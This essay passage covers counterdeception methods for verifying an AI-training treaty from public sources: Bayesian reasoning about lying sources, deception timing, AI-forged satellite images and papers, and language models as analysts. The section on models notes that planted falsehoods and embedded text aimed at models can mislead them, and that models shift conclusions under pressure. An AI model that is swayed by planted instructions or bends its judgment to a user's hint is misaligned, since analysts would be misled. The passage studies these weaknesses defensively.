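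Another reconstruction, Curnett's Purdue University poster *Implementing Bayesian Statistics from an Analysis of Competing Hypothesis Framework*, applies plain ACH and a counterdeception version to the Allied invasion of France in 1944. Plain ACH gives a 20% probability of a landing in Normandy, and the counterdeception version gives 85%. Like the earlier reconstruction, the poster does not show the estimates behind these figures.

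Both examples are famous deceptions, so they cannot show how often the method would raise a false alarm. A fairer test would give analysts unfamiliar cases, some with deception and some without, and count both missed deceptions and false alarms. Sadat's visit to Jerusalem would be a good model for the honest cases.

### When a witness may be lying

A Bayesian network can also distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. *Deception in evidential reasoning* (Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado, 2019) uses the example of a police investigation in which two inspectors report on whether a suspect is a mob hitman. There is a 10% chance that he is, and a 10% chance that both inspectors secretly work for the mob. Honest inspectors are right 95% of the time, while corrupt ones know the truth and always lie.

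Suppose both inspectors report that he is the hitman. There are three ways this could happen:

- They are corrupt and he is innocent: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- They are honest and right: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95² ≈ 0.081
- They are honest and both wrong: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 0.002

The chance that they are corrupt is therefore 0.09 / 0.173, or about 52%. The same method gives the other results.

| What the inspectors report | Chance that they are corrupt | Chance that he is the hitman |
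|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| Both say he is | 52% | 47% |
| Both say he is not | 1% | 1% |
| They disagree | 0% | 10% |

An independent witness helps settle both questions. When two inspectors accuse the suspect, the chance that they are corrupt is 52%. If a witness who is right 90% of the time (an invented figure) supports them, that chance falls to 11%. If the witness contradicts them, it rises to 89%.

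Pilditch and colleagues gave the scenario to 180 people in Britain and compared their answers with the network's. People were poor at judging the inspectors' reports on their own. When both inspectors cleared the suspect, only about one person in ten recognised that corruption had become less likely. When the inspectors disagreed, people put the chance of corruption at 25% on average, although two inspectors who always lie could not have disagreed.

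Participants did better once they had reports from a forensic expert and an eyewitness. Between 56% and 77% of each group then correctly judged whether corruption had become more or less likely, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Their numerical estimates were still often wrong. The participants were not trained analysts and typically spent less than nine minutes on the task, but the result supports looking for independent evidence before deciding whether a source is lying.

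The answers in the table depend on how the deceiver behaves. The corrupt inspectors say the opposite of the truth, but a state with something to hide would normally deny having a secret AI cluster whether or not it had one. Suppose two ministries behave this way if they are dishonest, and all the other figures are the same as for the inspectors. When both ministries deny having a cluster, the chance that they are dishonest rises from 10% to 12%, whereas for the inspectors it fell to 1%. Analysts should therefore work out what the particular deceiver would want them to believe before they estimate any likelihoods.

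### Weak evidence and ignorance

Plain ACH advises analysts to set weak evidence aside. Pope and colleagues object that this can help a deceiver, who will concentrate on faking or hiding the strongest indicators. The weak ones may then be the only evidence against his story. Suppose he plants one item that favours a false hypothesis by a factor of 20. Six genuine, independent items, each 0.6 times as likely under that hypothesis as under the true one, would cancel it out, since 20 × 0.6⁶ is about 0.9.

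Their own version of ACH uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. The probability is:

probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

With a base rate of 10%, an analyst who knows nothing about a site has an uncertainty of 1 and estimates a probability of 10%. A colleague who has studied the site thoroughly might have a belief of 0.1 and a disbelief of 0.9, which also gives a probability of 10%. The first analyst should revise that estimate much more readily when a new report arrives.

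The software also measures how much the evidence conflicts, which Pope and colleagues regard as a possible sign of deception. But evidence often conflicts even when no one is being deceptive. They also demonstrate the effect of weak evidence only with a made-up problem.

### How much do invented probabilities matter?

Almost every such calculation uses some numbers that nobody has measured. Sensitivity analysis tests how much the answer changes when those numbers change. In the original krypton example, the prior probability might reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 20%, and the chance of finding krypton without enrichment anywhere from 30% to 70%. The answer ranges from 6% to 43%, so the analyst can say that enrichment is probably not taking place but cannot defend 17% as a precise figure.

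He can also work out what would change his conclusion. With a prior of 10%, krypton makes enrichment more likely than not only if it turns up less than 10% of the time without enrichment. He therefore needs to know only roughly how often pipeline tests release krypton, since 40% and 60% would lead to the same conclusion.

The analyst should change the structure of the model as well as its probabilities, for example by supposing that one deceiver controls two of the channels. Changing the probabilities alone will not reveal a missing hypothesis or two reports that share a source.

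The numbers may not make analysts more accurate, but like an ACH matrix, they can show that two people disagree about only one thing, such as how common pipeline tests are.

### A deceiver who waits

So far we have treated the deceiver's habits as fixed, but a clever deceiver chooses when to lie. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asks when someone should use a resource that he may lose by using, such as a trusted double agent. If he uses it for something minor, he may not have it for something important.

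Axelrod illustrates the problem with a dice game in which the number rolled represents the stakes. His results fit a game in which a player who waits loses that number of dollars and rolls again, while a player who uses his resource wins twice that number and ends the game. Waiting for a three or higher wins $9 on average and loses $0.75 during the wait, for an average net gain of $8.25. Using the resource on the first roll gains $7 on average, and holding out for a six loses $3. The best policy is to wait for fairly high stakes, but not the highest.

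A later version, Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, drops the direct cost of waiting but allows the resource to become useless over time. The value of the resource, V, is:

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

The owner uses the resource only when the stakes reach a chosen threshold. In any year, p is the chance that the stakes reach that threshold, and G is his average gain when he uses the resource. P is the chance that an unused resource will still work next year, and S is the chance that a resource will still work after he uses it. A gain next year is worth only w times as much as the same gain now.

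In an invented example, a state has customs records that everyone trusts. If it keeps them accurate this year, there is a 95% chance that people will still trust them next year. If it falsifies them, the chance is 10%. Each year, there is a one-in-six chance that the stakes are 100; otherwise they are 1. With w at 0.9, the records are worth about 19 to a state that lies every year and about 61 to one that lies only when the stakes are 100.

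Good conduct when little is at stake is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is willing to deceive him. If a deceptive state would falsify 5% of its routine filings, and he has confirmed that 20 of them are accurate, the chance falls to about 4%. If it would lie only about something important, those 20 filings leave the chance at 10%. One accurate filing about something the state badly wanted to hide would be more useful. If a deceptive state would falsify such a filing 90% of the time, confirming that it is accurate lowers the chance from 10% to about 1%.

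A deceiver should not always save its resource for an important event. Axelrod credits William Harris with the point that such events are rare in peacetime and the resource may be lost before one occurs. A state might then do better to use it to influence its rivals' defence spending. Similarly, a government might falsify its AI records for years to make its competitors invest too little, even if no crisis ever came.

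Axelrod suggests that the potential for deception may increase as observational technology improves. He sees a partial remedy in dividing treaties into stages of similar importance, so that no single stage offers an unusually large reward for cheating. An AI agreement could, for example, reduce the permitted number of chips in several equal steps instead of all at once.

There is little evidence that governments behave as the model recommends. Axelrod and Iliev discuss four cases and conclude that the timing fits the model in three. In the fourth, China halted exports of rare earth minerals in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. They judge that China acted too early, since other countries responded by investing in their own supplies. The model is better at showing what a patient deceiver could gain than at predicting what a particular government will do. Its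 numbers are also hard to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev cite data on how long flaws in web browsers stay undiscovered, but nobody has similar data on falsified customs records.

### What publishing indicators gives away

If an analyst publishes his list of indicators, a deceiver can use it to improve his disguise. Suppose that a certain type of chiller is visible at 80% of clusters disguised as smelters and at 5% of genuine smelters. At a site with a 10% chance of being a cluster, finding the chiller raises the probability to 64%, and finding none lowers it to 2%. If the analyst publishes this indicator, and half of the cluster owners whose chillers would have been visible hide them, finding one raises the probability to only 47%, and finding none lowers it only to 7%. A state that wants to look stronger can install the chillers beside an empty hall.

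Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot correct flaws in an indicator they have never seen, and they have less reason to believe an accusation based on it. Publication can also make cheating harder. If a state knows that analysts compare electricity use with aluminium sales, it has to produce real aluminium or falsify the records of several organisations to deceive them.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the indicators that would be hard to fake or hide, and withhold those that an owner could quickly fix. The analyst can show the private ones to a few trusted reviewers. He can also publish a cryptographic hash of the dated list, a short code that does not reveal the list's contents but lets him prove later that he has not changed them.

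Axelrod's model also applies to the analyst's private indicators. If he uses one to expose a minor violation and explains how he did it, he may not be able to use it to expose a major one later. But owners redesign their buildings, and an indicator he saves for ten years may no longer work when he needs it.

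## Allow for machine-written sources and machine analysts

An indicator also loses value when it becomes easier to fake, and generative AI has made many indicators easier to fake at the same time. Honest researchers use the same tools, which changes what an ordinary public record looks like. The analysts who read that record use generative AI too.

### One actor, many matching documents

A deceiver who wanted papers, job advertisements and social media accounts to support one story used to need several writers who kept their details consistent. Now one person can give a language model a list of invented facts and have it draft everything. In June 2025, OpenAI described a small operation of this kind, probably run from China. Its operators used ChatGPT to write hostile comments about a Taiwanese game, and then an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

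Investigators have documented many forged satellite images and papers. Analysts can expect a full set of matching forgeries built around an AI programme, but the evidence so far doesn't show how well one would work.

In the earlier example of five indicators, a 10% chance that one deceiver had faked them all cut the likelihood ratio from 1,024 to 3.3. If easier forgery raises that chance to 30%, the ratio drops to 1.1, and finding all five is almost no evidence. If one of the five is beyond the deceiver's control, the ratio is still 5.4 at the same 30% chance. Jones's Lemma therefore still applies, but the analyst has to choose extra channels by how hard they are to fake. The table gives a rough assessment of this.

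| Channel | What AI makes cheap | What remains expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Text, figures and invented authors | Authors whom other researchers have met, and results that others can reproduce |
| Job advertisements | The advertisements and a company website | Former employees who describe the work |
| Social media | Profiles, portraits and posts | Copies of the account that an archive saved years ago |
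| Satellite images | A picture of any site | The same change in several operators' archives |
| Trade records | Matching invoices | The other country's customs data |

### Forged satellite images

Forged satellite images spread widely during the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) examines a "before and after" pair that the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, presented as showing an American radar in Qatar destroyed by a drone. The post had over 950,000 views. The site was actually a US naval base in Bahrain. The first image matched a Google Earth picture from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles, and the second was AI-generated.

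But Iran really had attacked that base, and genuine satellite images showed the damage. Exposing a forgery removes one piece of evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

Most of the known fakes contained obvious errors. An account impersonating MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images, posted a picture of a burning refinery with all the explosions at nearly the same stage. Another fake carried gibberish coordinates, according to Dawn. When news reports of an attack on an airport in Niger used an altered image, the satellite company Vantor compared it with its own picture from the same day. ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* recounts that the reports showed the wrong airport.

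These forgers needed attention for only a few days. A state hiding a computing cluster would instead want a dull image that nobody examines. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake trees. The repetition made the edit conspicuous, and other companies' images showed the buildings. An image generator could produce a more convincing forest.

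In July 2026 Google offered such a generator inside Google Earth, then withdrew it a day later. *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), from the American research organisation FAS, shows a fake Russian missile silo made with the tool beside a real one. FAS worries that governments will ask map companies under their influence to alter images of suspicious sites instead of blurring them. That would probably not deceive another country's military intelligence, but it could deceive analysts who rely on public maps. Purchased images can be altered too, as when a Dutch company sold FAS a doctored picture of an air base.

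### Can software or people spot the fakes?

Software detects forged satellite images well when they resemble its training examples. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on real and AI-generated images, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar material.

| Detector | Familiar generators and image sources | New generators | New generators and new image sources |
|---|---|---|---|
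| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

The last column is closest to the situation of an analyst, who doesn't know which generator a forger used. In that test, DINOv3-sup caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real images. If one image in a hundred is forged, only about 9% of the images it flags will be fakes. A flag may be good enough for deciding which images to examine first, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

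Results on a single collection can be misleading. AIDE scored 100% on an older collection after training on it, but 48% on images that Arndt and colleagues assembled. Arndt and colleagues criticise the older collection and another, DM-AER, for poor or unvaried fakes. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) drew its roughly 134,000 images from those same two collections, so its findings may not extend to newer forgeries.

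A forger can hide a row of chillers by changing only a small part of a real image. Arndt and colleagues also tested TruFor, a program that marks altered pixels. They scored it from 0 to 1, penalising both missed alterations and false alarms. After training on an older collection, TruFor scored 0.95 on that collection and 0.27 on their own.

Newer detectors may do better. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports 95 to 98% accuracy on images collected under realistic conditions, compared with 46 to 75% for most rival detectors. The detector was tested on AI-generated images in general, so its performance on satellite images is unknown.

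People are unreliable at telling generated images from real ones. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) distinguished real portraits from generated ones 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Radar images may be harder still, since they look strange to most people. *HuiYanEarth-SAR* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates a radar image for any coordinates on Earth. Two experts judged 12 images each, and mistook about 35% of the generated images for real ones and 33% of the real images for fakes. With so few judgements, these percentages are very uncertain. The images also have a resolution of 10 metres, too coarse to show much detail of a single building.

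### Fabricated papers and invented authors

Most documented paper forgery seems to serve careers rather than states, but it shows what is possible at little cost. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,988 papers to five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a website where researchers share their work. Many appeared to be machine-written and listed co-authors whom the investigators could not find anywhere else. About 1,000 seemed to exist to increase other people's citation counts. One author got 224 of their 436 citations from these papers.

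The investigators found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists in the suspicious set. A comparison set of almost 35,000 physics papers had 309 such groups, most of them very small, so the groups were about nine times as common per paper in the suspicious set. But they could collect only about a quarter of the references, so some lists that looked identical may have differed in the missing part. This check would also miss a more careful forger, who would vary the lists.

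Another set of fakes came to light because Elle O'Brien, a data scientist, checked who had cited her. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes how she found a reworded copy of her paper under the names of six people who didn't exist. Three of them supposedly worked at the same universities as O'Brien and her two co-authors. Her co-author Grischa Liebel found the originals behind other fakes by searching for distinctive terms that a model was unlikely to replace. The website that hosted 15 of the fakes has removed them all.

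It is still unclear who uploaded them. The researcher who gained the most citations denied any involvement and said he had reported the papers himself. Liebel and his colleague Sebastian Baltes point out that someone could use such a scheme to discredit a rival. Asking who benefits is a good way to find suspects, but it would be poor evidence of guilt here. The same caution applies to a fake paper that makes a foreign laboratory look deceitful.

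### Ordinary AI use changes the base rates

A reference to a work that doesn't exist used to be a strong sign of a fake paper. It is now a fairly common mistake, because language models invent references and some authors don't check them. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports an audit of 97.1 million references, which found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers. The automated check had a precision of 91%, so a few hundred of the flagged references may be genuine.

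The number of invented references per 10,000 papers rose from about four in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to The Decoder. By then, one paper in 277 contained at least one. The auditors suspect language models but have not ruled out other causes, such as companies that sell fake papers. One auditor says in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, and that many of these were probably honest mistakes.

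Suppose that one paper in a thousand is a deliberate forgery and that half of all forgeries contain an invented reference (both figures are made up). If 4 in 10,000 honest papers also contain one, the upper limit for 2023, a paper with an invented reference has a 56% chance of being a forgery. If the rate among honest papers rises to one in 277, that chance falls to 12%, even though the forgers' behaviour hasn't changed.

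Paper counts have changed too. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. In early November 2026, the public list for the 2027 meeting had 1,665 papers, even though the organisers had limited each author to five papers and required a video for each one. Papers without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, so the final number may be lower.

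STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the pressure to AI tools, which let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. It also reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 in successive years. Neither conference's total shows how much of the growth comes from AI, and some of the extra papers may be very good.

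An analyst who estimates research effort from the number of papers published will now overestimate it. Suppose a laboratory's researchers each used to write two papers a year, and AI tools let them write four. If the laboratory publishes 160 papers in a year, the old rate suggests 80 researchers when there are only 40. Measuring a laboratory's or country's share of all papers in the field helps a little. A country that went from 80 of 800 papers to 120 of 1,665 has increased its output by half, but its share has fallen from 10% to about 7%. This comparison assumes that AI speeds up everyone's writing equally, which it probably doesn't.

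A state can also hide its secret researchers' silence more easily now, because a language model can do most of the work on the minor papers that keep their names in the journals. The analyst should therefore give more weight to whether these researchers still give talks and answer questions about their work. The STOC conference requires videos for a similar reason. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) expects the videos to confirm that at least one author understands the paper, because a convincing AI-generated video of the required length would be too expensive for now.

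### Language models as analysts

Language models can search in many languages, extract names and dates from thousands of documents, and draft reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) argues that manual work can no longer keep up with the volume of public information. This is a good reason to use models for collection, but the evidence that they can judge what they collect is weaker.

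Early tests of document analysis by models gave mixed results. Several studies of reports on computer attacks found that models extracted details with around 90% accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) used full-length reports and repeated the same questions, and found the models inconsistent and overconfident. Models have improved greatly since then, so the paper's error rates are out of date, but repeating a question is still an easy way to check for inconsistency.

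Models have also judged whether people were lying. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) gave a model recordings of people under questioning, some honest and some lying. It correctly identified 86% of the lies but only 20% of the truthful statements, which is 53% accuracy with equal numbers of each. If it performed the same way on 100 honest ministries under questioning, it would wrongly label about 80 of them as lying. In a more casual setting, the model tended to classify people as honest.

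*Before the Action* (2026) tests how well models generate hypotheses about events that have not happened yet, and includes ACH among its techniques. A model may well suggest an explanation that an analyst has overlooked, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. *GroundWork* (2026), a tool for comparing competing judgments, was evaluated through worked scenarios and experts' opinions, which can show that analysts find the tool useful but not that it makes them more accurate. ACH did not make human analysts more accurate in experiments, so a matrix that a model has filled in deserves no special trust.

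The result most relevant to counterdeception comes from *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), which compared the conclusions of fourteen leading models under neutral conditions with their conclusions under pressure towards a particular answer. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the easiest to shift. An analyst who asks a model to "find the signs of deception in these filings" applies that kind of pressure, probably without meaning to. He may do better with a slightly less accurate model whose answer stays the same when he changes the wording.

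### False material in what models read

Models can also repeat falsehoods planted in their sources. In early 2024 a Swedish team published two blog posts and two papers about "bixonimania", a disease it had invented. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the papers' lead author had a made-up name that translates roughly as "lying loser". The papers also referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, but several major chatbots later described the disease as real. Futurism reports that ChatGPT at first described it as probably made up, then a few days later as real.

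The fake papers also deceived people. According to AI Central, a journal published an article that cited them, then retracted it after questions from *Nature*. Before the retraction, an analyst could have found two papers, a journal article and several chatbots that all supported the disease's existence, though their claims all came from one team.

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, measured a related weakness in 2025. They gave six models 300 invented medical cases, each with one made-up detail, such as a nonexistent disease or test. Depending on the model and the instructions, 50 to 82% of the answers accepted or elaborated on the false detail. A warning in the instructions reduced the average from 66% to 44%. Current models may do better, but the analyst should not assume that a warning solves the problem.

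These tests used falsehoods that a doctor could have recognised. A state would plant false material that fitted the rest of the record, and before publishing its documents it could test them on the commercial models that analysts use. Documents can also contain text meant to influence the model's behaviour rather than inform a human reader. The analyst should therefore treat everything a model reads as a possible controlled channel.

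### When everyone uses the same model

Analysts who consult the same model are less independent than they look. Suppose each of three analysts has a 20% chance of missing a forgery. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If all three accept one model's summary, they will all miss it 20% of the time. Even if only half of each analyst's errors come from the shared model, all three will miss it about 10% of the time, so the second and third analysts add much less protection than independent analysts would.

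Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors. The study did not include analysts working with models, so the size of the effect in a real monitoring team is unknown.

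For this reason, the advice to average three people's estimates should also require them to write down their probabilities before any of them consults a model. If all three have already read the same machine-written summary, the average will mostly reflect that summary.

### Working precautions

A provenance record shows where each item came from and what has happened to it since. For every file, the analyst notes who published it first, where and when he obtained it, and which tools have processed it. He also keeps an untouched copy and its cryptographic hash. If an independent archive saved a web page several years ago, that copy is especially useful, because a forger would have had to plan that far ahead. The date printed on a document is much weaker evidence. Some of the older papers on the suspicious ResearchGate accounts appeared to be genuine work that the account holders had recently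 uploaded to claim some of the credit.

The original file is better than a screenshot. For a satellite image, the analyst should ask the operator for the picture and its time of capture, then look for the same feature in images from another operator, preferably one based in a different country. These checks can be difficult when they matter most. During the Iran war, several companies restricted access to their images, and forgeries partly took their place.

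Watermarks and signed file histories can help analysts establish where a file came from, when they are present. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in images from its generators, and journalists found it in one of the fakes from the war. A missing watermark proves little, since other generators don't add it. Content Credentials, an industry standard, attach a signed history to a file. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed, but the signer may have been dishonest.

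Human checks are slow, so the analyst should save them for the few items that decide the conclusion. If the case against the supposed smelter depends on a paper by one of its engineers, a person should open the paper, look up its references, and find out whether anyone has met the author. That person should also read the passage in the original language, or ask someone who can, because a model's translation or summary may have left out the one odd detail.

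Separating collection from judgment also makes sense. One model can gather documents and list their contents without seeing the hypotheses. A person or a different model then judges the originals without seeing the first model's opinion of them. If a model does the judging, the analyst can ask it the same question three ways: neutrally, with a hint that the site is honest, and with a hint that it is not. If the answers follow the hints, the analyst should disregard the model's judgment.

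None of these studies shows how much such a routine would improve accuracy, but a team can measure this by testing the routine on a mix of known forgeries and honest documents. The forgeries should come from generators that are new to the team's detection software, or the results will resemble those in the first column of the detector table.

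## A worked case: is a state hiding an AI training cluster?

Suppose a state has signed an agreement limiting AI training, and an analyst abroad wants to know whether the state is complying, using only public sources. The state and the probabilities are invented, but the sources work as real ones did in 2025 and 2026.

The terms come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. No training run may use more than 10²⁴ operations, and nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted number of operations.

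An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that, so reaching the limit would take about 700,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips, drawing about a megawatt, could do it in 29 days. Satellite searches become unreliable below about 10 megawatts, so the analyst has to narrow the question to whether the state has an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips or more. Even a confident "no" would not rule out a smaller cluster that also breaks the treaty.

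### Who controls each source

| Source | Who can alter it | Who can close it | What the state cannot easily reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | The authors, and the ministry that funds them | The state, for databases at home | Copies and co-authors abroad |
| Job advertisements | The employer | The employer, or the state by order | Former employees who have left the country |
| Procurement notices | The agency that is buying | The government | Copies that outsiders have saved |
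| Trade records | The importer, the exporter and both customs offices | Each government, for its own half | The other country's half |
| Company filings | The company | The company registry | Filings by foreign suppliers and investors |
| Electricity data | The utility, or an owner who generates his own power | The utility or the energy ministry | Heat that satellites can measure |
| Commercial satellite images | The site's owner, by changing what is there, or the image company | The image company or the government that licenses it | Archives in other countries |

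Governments often close sources instead of altering them. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign institutions off from part of its collection, including dissertations and conference papers. In July 2026 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Such limits would keep outsiders from testing how well the models perform, one of the few indicators they can measure for themselves. A draft list of export controls that October was milder and would leave some digital services outside the controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

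A government's decision to close a source of information is weak evidence about any one project, because the closure also hides honest laboratories and governments have ordinary reasons for it, such as protecting trade secrets. The analyst should note the date of the closure and stop treating a lack of findings from that source as reassuring.

Procurement notices can contain surprisingly revealing details. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought in about six months. The buyers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in a document, and considers its total almost certainly too low. A ministry could defeat this method by telling buyers to write "computing equipment" instead of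 naming the chips.

Trade records are more robust because two governments keep them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of the gap could be innocent, since importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they are sending them.

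The Chinese figure may well be the more reliable of the two. Selling these chips is legal inside China (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026), so importers there had less to hide. Under an AI agreement, the buyer would be the one breaking the rules, and the analyst would have to distrust the importing country's figure instead.

Trade totals can also be ambiguous even when the exporter and importer both report them accurately. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia may have been building data centres, passing chips on to China, or doing both.

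Company statements need checking even when nobody is hiding anything. In April 2025 the builder Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes an image taken 18 days earlier, in which the foundations were still unfinished. The steel was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

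The same work describes xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The local utility reported supplying 150 megawatts that May, but this figure excluded the turbines' output. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise warn that an owner can defeat power monitoring at any scale by generating electricity off the grid.

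### How analysts count chips today

Once Epoch has found a data centre, it uses models to estimate the site's power and computing capacity, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this approach to a site in Inner Mongolia, where work began after an official ceremony in October 2023. The power estimate relies partly on the cooling equipment visible from above.

Epoch judged that one building was running by June 2025 because satellite images showed coloured smears on some of its cooling fans. Satellites often photograph each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade leaves a smear. Later clues included water vapour above the towers, parked cars, and a local government notice. By August 2026 Epoch estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

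Running fans are hard to fake for long, but the chip count also depends on published figures that outsiders cannot check. For example, Epoch assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the whole district. If the true share were 50% and everything else stayed the same, the estimate would fall to about 53,000 chips. An American entry quoted by 404 Media has the same weakness, because Epoch inferred that 110,000 chips were operating partly from turbines that looked connected and partly from posts by Elon Musk.

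Chips with no known location are harder to count. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch later estimated that all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 were together equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated that figure in two ways. Evidence about chips that left legitimate supply chains suggested 530,000, and evidence about dealers who resell them in China suggested 700,000. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence and both rely heavily on investigative journalism. The ranges are also so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway.

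The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and news reports allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 375,000 if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, or 3 million if they had found 10%. Epoch's range is lower because it discounts the allegations, most of which have not yet been tested in court. One of the largest allegations involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

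Analysts should record planned chip purchases separately from chips already obtained. For example, Quartz reports that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China's western deserts but lacked the American licences needed to buy them legally.

Given these figures, the analyst cannot dismiss a hidden cluster of 30,000 chips on the grounds that no state could obtain that many in secret. Epoch's central estimate for China is 22 times that number.

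### The file before any arithmetic

The analyst has decided to watch one province, where a closed aluminium smelter left behind a large grid connection. He applies the methods in order and keeps the output of each.

1. He lists the likely disguises. The state could put the chips in the old smelter, mix them into an ordinary cloud-computing centre, generate their power on site, or rent chips abroad. Next to each he writes which sources might still reveal it. For rented chips, no source inside the province would.
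2. He writes down his expectation, an 80% chance that the state is complying, and his reason, which is that it would lose access to foreign chips if anyone caught it cheating. He adds that the other signatories would also like this to be true.
3. He compares the province with what he would expect to see if it had no hidden cluster. Its researchers publish and its laboratories recruit as usual. But the utility's annual report includes a steady load of 30 megawatts that its list of large customers does not explain.
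4. He traces each source to its origin. One ministry funds all the laboratories, so he counts papers and hiring as a single item. The procurement website closed two years ago, the trade records do not separate AI servers from other computers, and the company filings are uninformative. Satellite images show several buildings large enough to hold a cluster. He gives these sources a likelihood ratio of 1 for now.
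5. He chooses three hypotheses. Under compliance, there is no hidden cluster. Under an undisguised violation, the state has built one without a cover plan. Under a disguised violation, it has built one and also simulates compliance, for example by making its researchers keep publishing.

Thirty megawatts could power about 30,000 H100s, enough to reach the treaty's limit in a day. Going by the figures for Horinger, the same power would run enough of Huawei's less efficient chips to match about 14,000 H100s.

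### Three hypotheses and two pieces of evidence

The inputs in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often a cheating state's papers look normal.

| | Compliance | Undisguised violation | Disguised violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Chance of normal papers and hiring | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability after papers and hiring | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
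| Chance of an unexplained load | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability after the load | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

With three hypotheses, Bayes' rule divides each product of the first two rows (0.72, 0.045 and 0.045) by their total, 0.81. (Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 1.)

The probability of a violation falls from 20% to 11%, but only because an undisguised violation is now less likely. A state with a cover plan would keep its researchers publishing as usual, so the papers don't help the analyst distinguish a disguised violation from compliance. Compliance is still 16 times as likely as a disguised violation, as it was before the analyst read any papers.

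The load has a much larger effect. The analyst thinks it would appear in 5% of cases if the state were complying, 60% if it had an undisguised cluster, and 40% if it had a disguised one, since a careful state would try to hide its power use too. The same calculation now gives 44% for compliance, 33% for an undisguised cluster and 22% for a disguised one. Compliance is still the most likely, but the two kinds of violation together now have a probability of 56%.

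Plain ACH would rank a disguised violation first, although it is the least probable of the three hypotheses, because no evidence counts against it. The load counts against compliance, and the normal papers count against an undisguised violation.

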